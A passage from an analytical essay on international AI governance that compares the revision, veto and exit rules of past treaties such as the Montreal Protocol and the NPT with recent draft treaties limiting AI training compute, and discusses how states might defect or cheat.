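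The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. The parties have reached consensus each time, so no government has yet had to obey an adjustment it voted against. Still, the possibility of a vote gives objecting governments a reason to compromise.

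The rule also has limits that make it easier to accept. An adjustment can apply only to chemicals the protocol already controls. The parties need an amendment to add new ones, as they did in 2016 with a group of refrigerant gases, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A party can leave with a year's notice once four years have passed since it took on the main controls, but none has done so.

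China and India stayed out at first, mainly because of the cost to developing countries. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help cover that cost, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. India rejected two treaties as unfair but joined a third after its members changed the terms. But money, which could largely cover the cost of new refrigerators, could not have removed India's fear of China's bomb.

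### Whether rigid treaties lost more members

| Treaty | Who can propose a change | Who can block it | How a party leaves | What dissatisfied states did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Any of the five powers | Any of the five powers | Two years' notice, from the end of 1936 | Japan ended the treaty |
| UN Charter, Article 14 | Any member (recommendations only) | More than a third of those voting | No rule | Bolivia kept pressing its claim; Indonesia left for 20 months over another issue |
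| Test-ban treaty, 1963 | Any party | The United States, Britain or Russia | Three months' notice | Forced a conference in 1991 and stayed |
| NPT, 1968 | Any party | Any nuclear-weapon state, or any party on the IAEA Board | Three months' notice with reasons | India stayed out; North Korea left |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Any party | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | One year's notice after four years | China and India waited for better terms and then joined |

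On a simple count, the treaties that were hardest to revise did not lose more members than the others. The NPT has lost at most one party in more than half a century, and the 1963 treaty has lost none. The Washington treaty, which provided for conferences and had an expiry date, lost Japan and collapsed. But although it was easy to end, it was also hard to revise, because any of the five powers could refuse a new ratio. Of these treaties, only the Montreal Protocol lets a majority change binding terms without giving any single state a veto, and no party has left it.

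Departures from the NPT are also a poor measure of dissatisfaction with it. They leave out India, which never joined, and Iraq and Libya, which ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. Other members protested openly but stayed. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

States also had reasons to stay that were unrelated to amendment rules. Most members of the NPT never wanted a bomb, and many of those that might have wanted one had an American security guarantee or feared that their neighbours would build one too. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders, and industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals sooner than many had expected. Five treaties on such different subjects cannot show how much the revision rule mattered, but they are evidence that a treaty can survive for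 decades with a veto for a few powers, and that states will sometimes accept a rule that lets others outvote them if the subject is narrow and someone helps with the cost.

A closer parallel to the Japanese case is the 1990 treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. It set equal totals for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which broke up soon afterwards. Russia wanted new limits, and the parties signed a revised treaty in 1999, but the NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the 1990 treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023, during its war with Ukraine. Like Japan, Russia had a real complaint about terms that others would not change, but it also had ambitions that no acceptable revision would have satisfied.

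## Whether an AI security order that cannot be revised invites defection

As of late November 2026, no binding treaty limits the development of dangerous AI systems. Governments have not yet built an AI security order, meaning a set of international rules and institutions that limits or supervises such systems, so no state has had the chance to defect from one by leaving, cheating or refusing to join. Anyone applying the League's experience to AI has to work from draft treaties, nearly all by researchers, and from the little that the United States and China have agreed.

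### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The American statement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

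On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*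 (2026) is vaguer, saying that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a stronger claim, which neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account confirms.

The United States and China are not known to have signed a text on AI in Shenzhen. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Three days before he met Xi, his administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The two leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen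 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its text, included in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), leaves out national defence. Any state can apply to join, but the existing signatories must all approve, according to LexBlog.

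### Draft treaties on training

Most drafts would limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has usually produced more capable models, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. They favor audits over a ban on large models. Above their threshold, a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) would audit developers and could order a pause.

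The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than developers used for strong models in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods.

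*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a related draft with different voting rules. It accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and its authors admit that they are not well versed in international law. Under *Article XIV*, any party can propose an amendment, and a majority of the governing council can change definitions. *Article XV* gives the treaty no end date.

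In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when such limits should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a compute limit and that some less capable states have not. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveys, on nuclear weapons, warships, germ weapons and the environment, specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit.

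| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The treaty; a technical body can adjust them unless the United States or China objects | The treaty; a secretariat can change definitions with a council majority | The signatories |
| Who can change the main terms | The United States and China, by consensus | Any party can propose an amendment | The signatories, after the new organisation proposes conditions |
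| What is exempt | Small training runs and uses judged safe, such as medical technology | Not compared here | Training below the limit |
| How long it lasts | No end date; review every three years | No end date | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| How a state leaves | 12 months' notice, giving up or disabling its large chip clusters | 12 months' notice, showing that it cannot build dangerous AI | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

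None of these drafts exempts a country by name, but Scher and colleagues would let developers keep using models they trained before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each.

### Whether the terms would be unequal

The League comparison depends first on whether an AI agreement would preserve an unequal distribution of powerful models. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let countries keep the powerful models they already had but bar countries without one from building their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date had a similar effect on India. The effect would be milder for AI because developers have published many large models for anyone to download, although usually not their most capable ones.

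Political control would be less equal than access to old models. The draft's council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and the technical body must tell them everything it learns. Their inspectors could stop a training run in India or France, but Indian and French inspectors could not stop one in the United States or China. The draft also monitors chips instead of rationing them, so a country with more chips could run more copies of the permitted models.

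The United States would still give up a great deal. Scher and colleagues accept that it would lose its technological lead under their agreement, and China would get an equal vote while its developers were behind. Every other country, including those with no AI industry, would get some protection from a disaster that could reach them wherever it began, whereas Hungary received nothing comparable for the land it lost at Trianon.

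The 1919 limits on the German army are a closer parallel to an AI agreement than the frontiers are, because the victors described German disarmament as the start of a general reduction in armaments. An AI agreement that described its inequalities as temporary would create the same expectation, and the same grievance if the inequalities remained. The premise that an unrevisable order invites defection is therefore fairly strong for states outside the council and weak between the United States and China.

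### How fast power could shift

Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If these rough figures are right, change could come much faster than in the 1930s, when Germany took about six years to go from a small army to a European war.

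They also describe a race without an agreement. An effective limit on training would slow the changes that might make the agreement look out of date. The Treaty of Versailles, by contrast, limited German arms but could not stop German industry from recovering, so Germany's potential strength outgrew its legal position.

Better training methods are the harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what would have taken 243 (3⁵) times as much at the start. To keep the same cap on ability, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹, which 16 H100 chips could reach in three days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary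 progress.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. If some research continued despite the restrictions, a training limit that nobody could revise would steadily weaken, even though no member had voted to change it. A frontier such as the one between Hungary and Romania, by contrast, meant the same in 1935 as in 1920. An AI agreement would therefore need revision even if every member thought it fair.

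### Who could block a change

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let either the United States or China block an amendment. Other parties could only send recommendations, which the council could ignore. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. Amendment would be easier than under the League's unanimity rule because only two governments would have to agree, but a state that neither of them supported would have no more chance than Hungary had of getting the terms revised.

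Smaller states would also face a danger that Article 19 did not create. An amendment would bind everyone as soon as the two council members agreed, whereas the League Assembly could never have changed Poland's frontier without Poland's consent. The United States and China might therefore tighten India's obligations over its objection. Poland and the Little Entente fought the Four-Power Pact in 1933 because they feared such an arrangement. Scher and colleagues leave room for more council members and expect major powers to join only if the terms suit them, so negotiations would probably add members to the council, each with a veto.

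The veto also covers enforcement. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could refuse one on its own territory. Article 15 of the Covenant was better in one respect, because it did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to check compliance.

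Under Finke's proposal, the limits end after five years unless the signatories agree on new conditions or, failing that, a two-year extension. A government that wants to train larger models therefore only has to withhold its agreement and wait. This reverses the effect of Article 19, which left the treaty in force when members disagreed and so favoured the states that benefited from it. Finke mentions a variation that would require agreement only from a chosen group of signatories, but that brings back the question of who belongs to the group.

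### Whether defection is feasible

A state could defect openly by withdrawing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would only have to state that, in its own judgement, extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it would lose its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still use sabotage or military force against it after it left if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Finke expects far weaker enforcement and thinks great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

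A severe exit rule reduces open departures, but it also makes joining riskier. A government that doubted the agreement would last might prefer to stay out or cheat in secret. Scher and colleagues propose denying AI chips to non-members. That would give countries that import chips a strong reason to join, but it would be a weaker reason for countries that make their own.

Cheating requires hidden chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. Scaling that figure up gives the times below, although large clusters usually lose some efficiency and newer chips are faster.

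| H100 chips | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time to reach 100 times the limit | Chance of discovery, on the draft's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Below the level at which monitoring begins |
| 1,600 | 1 week | 2 years | Depends largely on the host government |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | About 4 months | Intelligence services could probably find it |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | About 12 days | Hard to hide |

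A state that concealed a few thousand chips could break the limit within days. But it would first have to keep the chips off every sales record, find people to run them, and trust those people to stay silent even though the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers. A small research group that finds a more efficient method is harder to guard against, because it might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

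Technology cannot yet reliably solve this problem. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training above a critical level. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that such plans rely on tools that are not ready for a treaty, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Scher and colleagues thought it might take two to five years to make chips secure enough for remote monitoring, and proposed using inspectors until then.

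Germany also cheated before it defected openly. In the 1920s it secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, but it needed years of visible preparation to turn them into a large army. Other governments might have only weeks to notice a hidden AI training run.

States would differ greatly in their ability to defect. The United States and China have the chips, the researchers and the power to resist sanctions, and they would also have the vetoes. Many of the states with the best reason to complain would be the least able to act alone. Hungary was in that position, and it attached itself to Germany. A dissatisfied state could similarly host data centres for a stronger state that had left the agreement, or help it obtain chips.

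### Whether revision would keep states in

No AI agreement has tested whether a credible revision mechanism would prevent defection, so the best evidence is what governments want. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China also opposes American chip controls. An equal vote on a council would meet part of China's demands, but the United States imposes those controls outside any AI treaty and could keep them unless the treaty covered them.

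India is not known to have stated its terms for joining a limit on compute. Its record suggests it would scrutinize any limit designed to suit existing powers, since it refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty but joined the Montreal Protocol once funding was available to help with the cost. A council seat and access to computing power might matter more to India than a higher training limit.

The United States poses a different problem. Trump objects to international control as such, so an amendment procedure would not satisfy him. The interwar argument was about rising states that wanted more than the settlement gave them, but in AI the leading state has the most to lose from a limit and may be the first to refuse one. The League had a similar weakness, because it had to defend the settlement without the United States.

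Revision would work best for states with limited aims, such as cheaper medicine, economic growth or a voice in the rules. Turkey's request over the Straits was similarly limited. Revision would work badly for a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority, since no agreed share of the benefits would be worth as much to it as winning the race. That government also could not convincingly promise to share its advantage afterwards, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem.

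Even then, fair terms might help the other members. A government that broke an AI agreement with reasonable terms would lack the excuse that Hitler had until 1939, and other states might find it easier to agree on sanctions. This is probably a better argument for revision than the hope that revision would satisfy every defector.

### The case for limits that are hard to change

Scher and colleagues argue that an outsider who built a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a massive nuclear war. If they are right, an AI agreement could not survive a breach as the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's building a bomb. That would make it more important to keep every capable state in the agreement, but it would also rule out letting a state train more dangerous models in exchange for staying.

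The same danger should reduce the temptation to defect, because a reckless developer would put its own country at risk. But this would restrain only governments that believe the danger is real. Finke assumes that signatories would fear AI roughly as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and expects them to accept more intrusion if they do. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that AI was almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management. A government with that view could easily see a strict limit as a rival's attempt to hold it back.

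If the limits were easy to revise, companies would work hard to loosen them. Finke warns that developers would try to satisfy the wording of any condition for raising a limit, whether or not the danger had passed. Opponents of AI might keep the limits in place after they had stopped being useful. If the test were an absence of harmful incidents, someone could cause an incident to delay a decision.

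Choosing a test is also difficult because accuracy can conflict with ease of verification. Finke rates a fixed time limit as easy to verify but a poor measure of risk. Progress in safety research gets the best rating for accuracy but is harder to verify, partly because experts disagree about how much would be enough. The word "inapplicable" in Article 19 raised the same problem, but a mistake about AI might be impossible to correct.

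Revision might also be too slow. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to reconsider compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. Scher and colleagues propose letting the head of a technical body change the limits immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could prevent a lasting reduction in the limits.

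These objections are strong against an easy procedure for raising the training limit, but much weaker against one for changing who sits on the council, who carries out inspections and who gets access to permitted models. A treaty could set one revision rule for the limit and others for these terms. Interwar governments could not separate security from territory in this way, because the same frontiers both kept the peace and determined who held the land.

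The separation would never be complete, because a lower training limit would hurt a country without older models more than one that already had them, and access to more chips could make cheating easier. Even so, a government might accept a strict limit for longer if it could gain a larger role in running the system.

### Reviews, expiry dates, votes and shared access

Scheduled reviews are the least demanding remedy. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. A state would then not have to raise its grievance alone, as it did under Article 19. Scher and colleagues provide for a conference only every three years, which looks slow for a technology in which leads are measured in months. In either case, meeting would not help much if the same governments could refuse every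 change. Members should at least have to answer a proposal with reasons and a recorded vote.

Expiry dates would give dissatisfied states more bargaining power, since the order could not continue without their agreement, but the least cautious government would have the same power. Finke also expects companies to use the final months to prepare for larger training runs, which could make that period the most dangerous of the term. Finke cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a relative success that gave no early right to leave, but Japan ended it on the first date its terms allowed.

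An expiry date would be safer if it applied to privileges instead of limits. Seats on the council and special rights over inspections could lapse after five years unless the members renewed them, while the training limit stayed in force. The United States and China would probably resist giving up permanent seats, as other great powers have, but under this rule they would have to bargain with the other members to keep their seats.

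Allowing a large majority to approve changes, as the Montreal Protocol does, could prevent one beneficiary from blocking them all. For AI, the voting rule should depend on whether a change tightens or loosens the restrictions. Lowering the training limit, for instance, might require two thirds of the members, including a majority of the states with leading developers and a majority of those without. Raising it could require the same votes plus the consent of the United States and China. That would prevent a coalition of states impatient to raise the limit from doing so alone, but a great power might refuse to join if others could tighten its obligations without its vote. States would be more likely to accept majority voting on narrower subjects, such as inspection methods or access to approved models.

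Sharing the benefits of AI would most directly address states' fear of permanent exclusion. A draft by Tolga Bilge, summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, would allow models above 10²³ FLOP only in a joint international laboratory and ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Members could share a model that none of them could lawfully build alone. Finke doubts that many governments would accept such a powerful new body. Finke also warns against making one country's participation a condition for lifting the limits, because that country could keep them in force by staying out.

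Access to finished services would be simpler. Members could be guaranteed computing time for medicine, science or public services, under supervision that stopped them from using it for prohibited training. Money could pay for much of this, but it would not satisfy a state that wanted military advantage.

Such a guarantee would also need protection from the supplier's politics. The American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A government that depended on American chips or data centres would want to know that Washington could not cut it off over an unrelated quarrel. Shared facilities in several countries, under a contract that no single supplier could cancel, would give it more security than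 a promise of access and give inspectors more places to watch.
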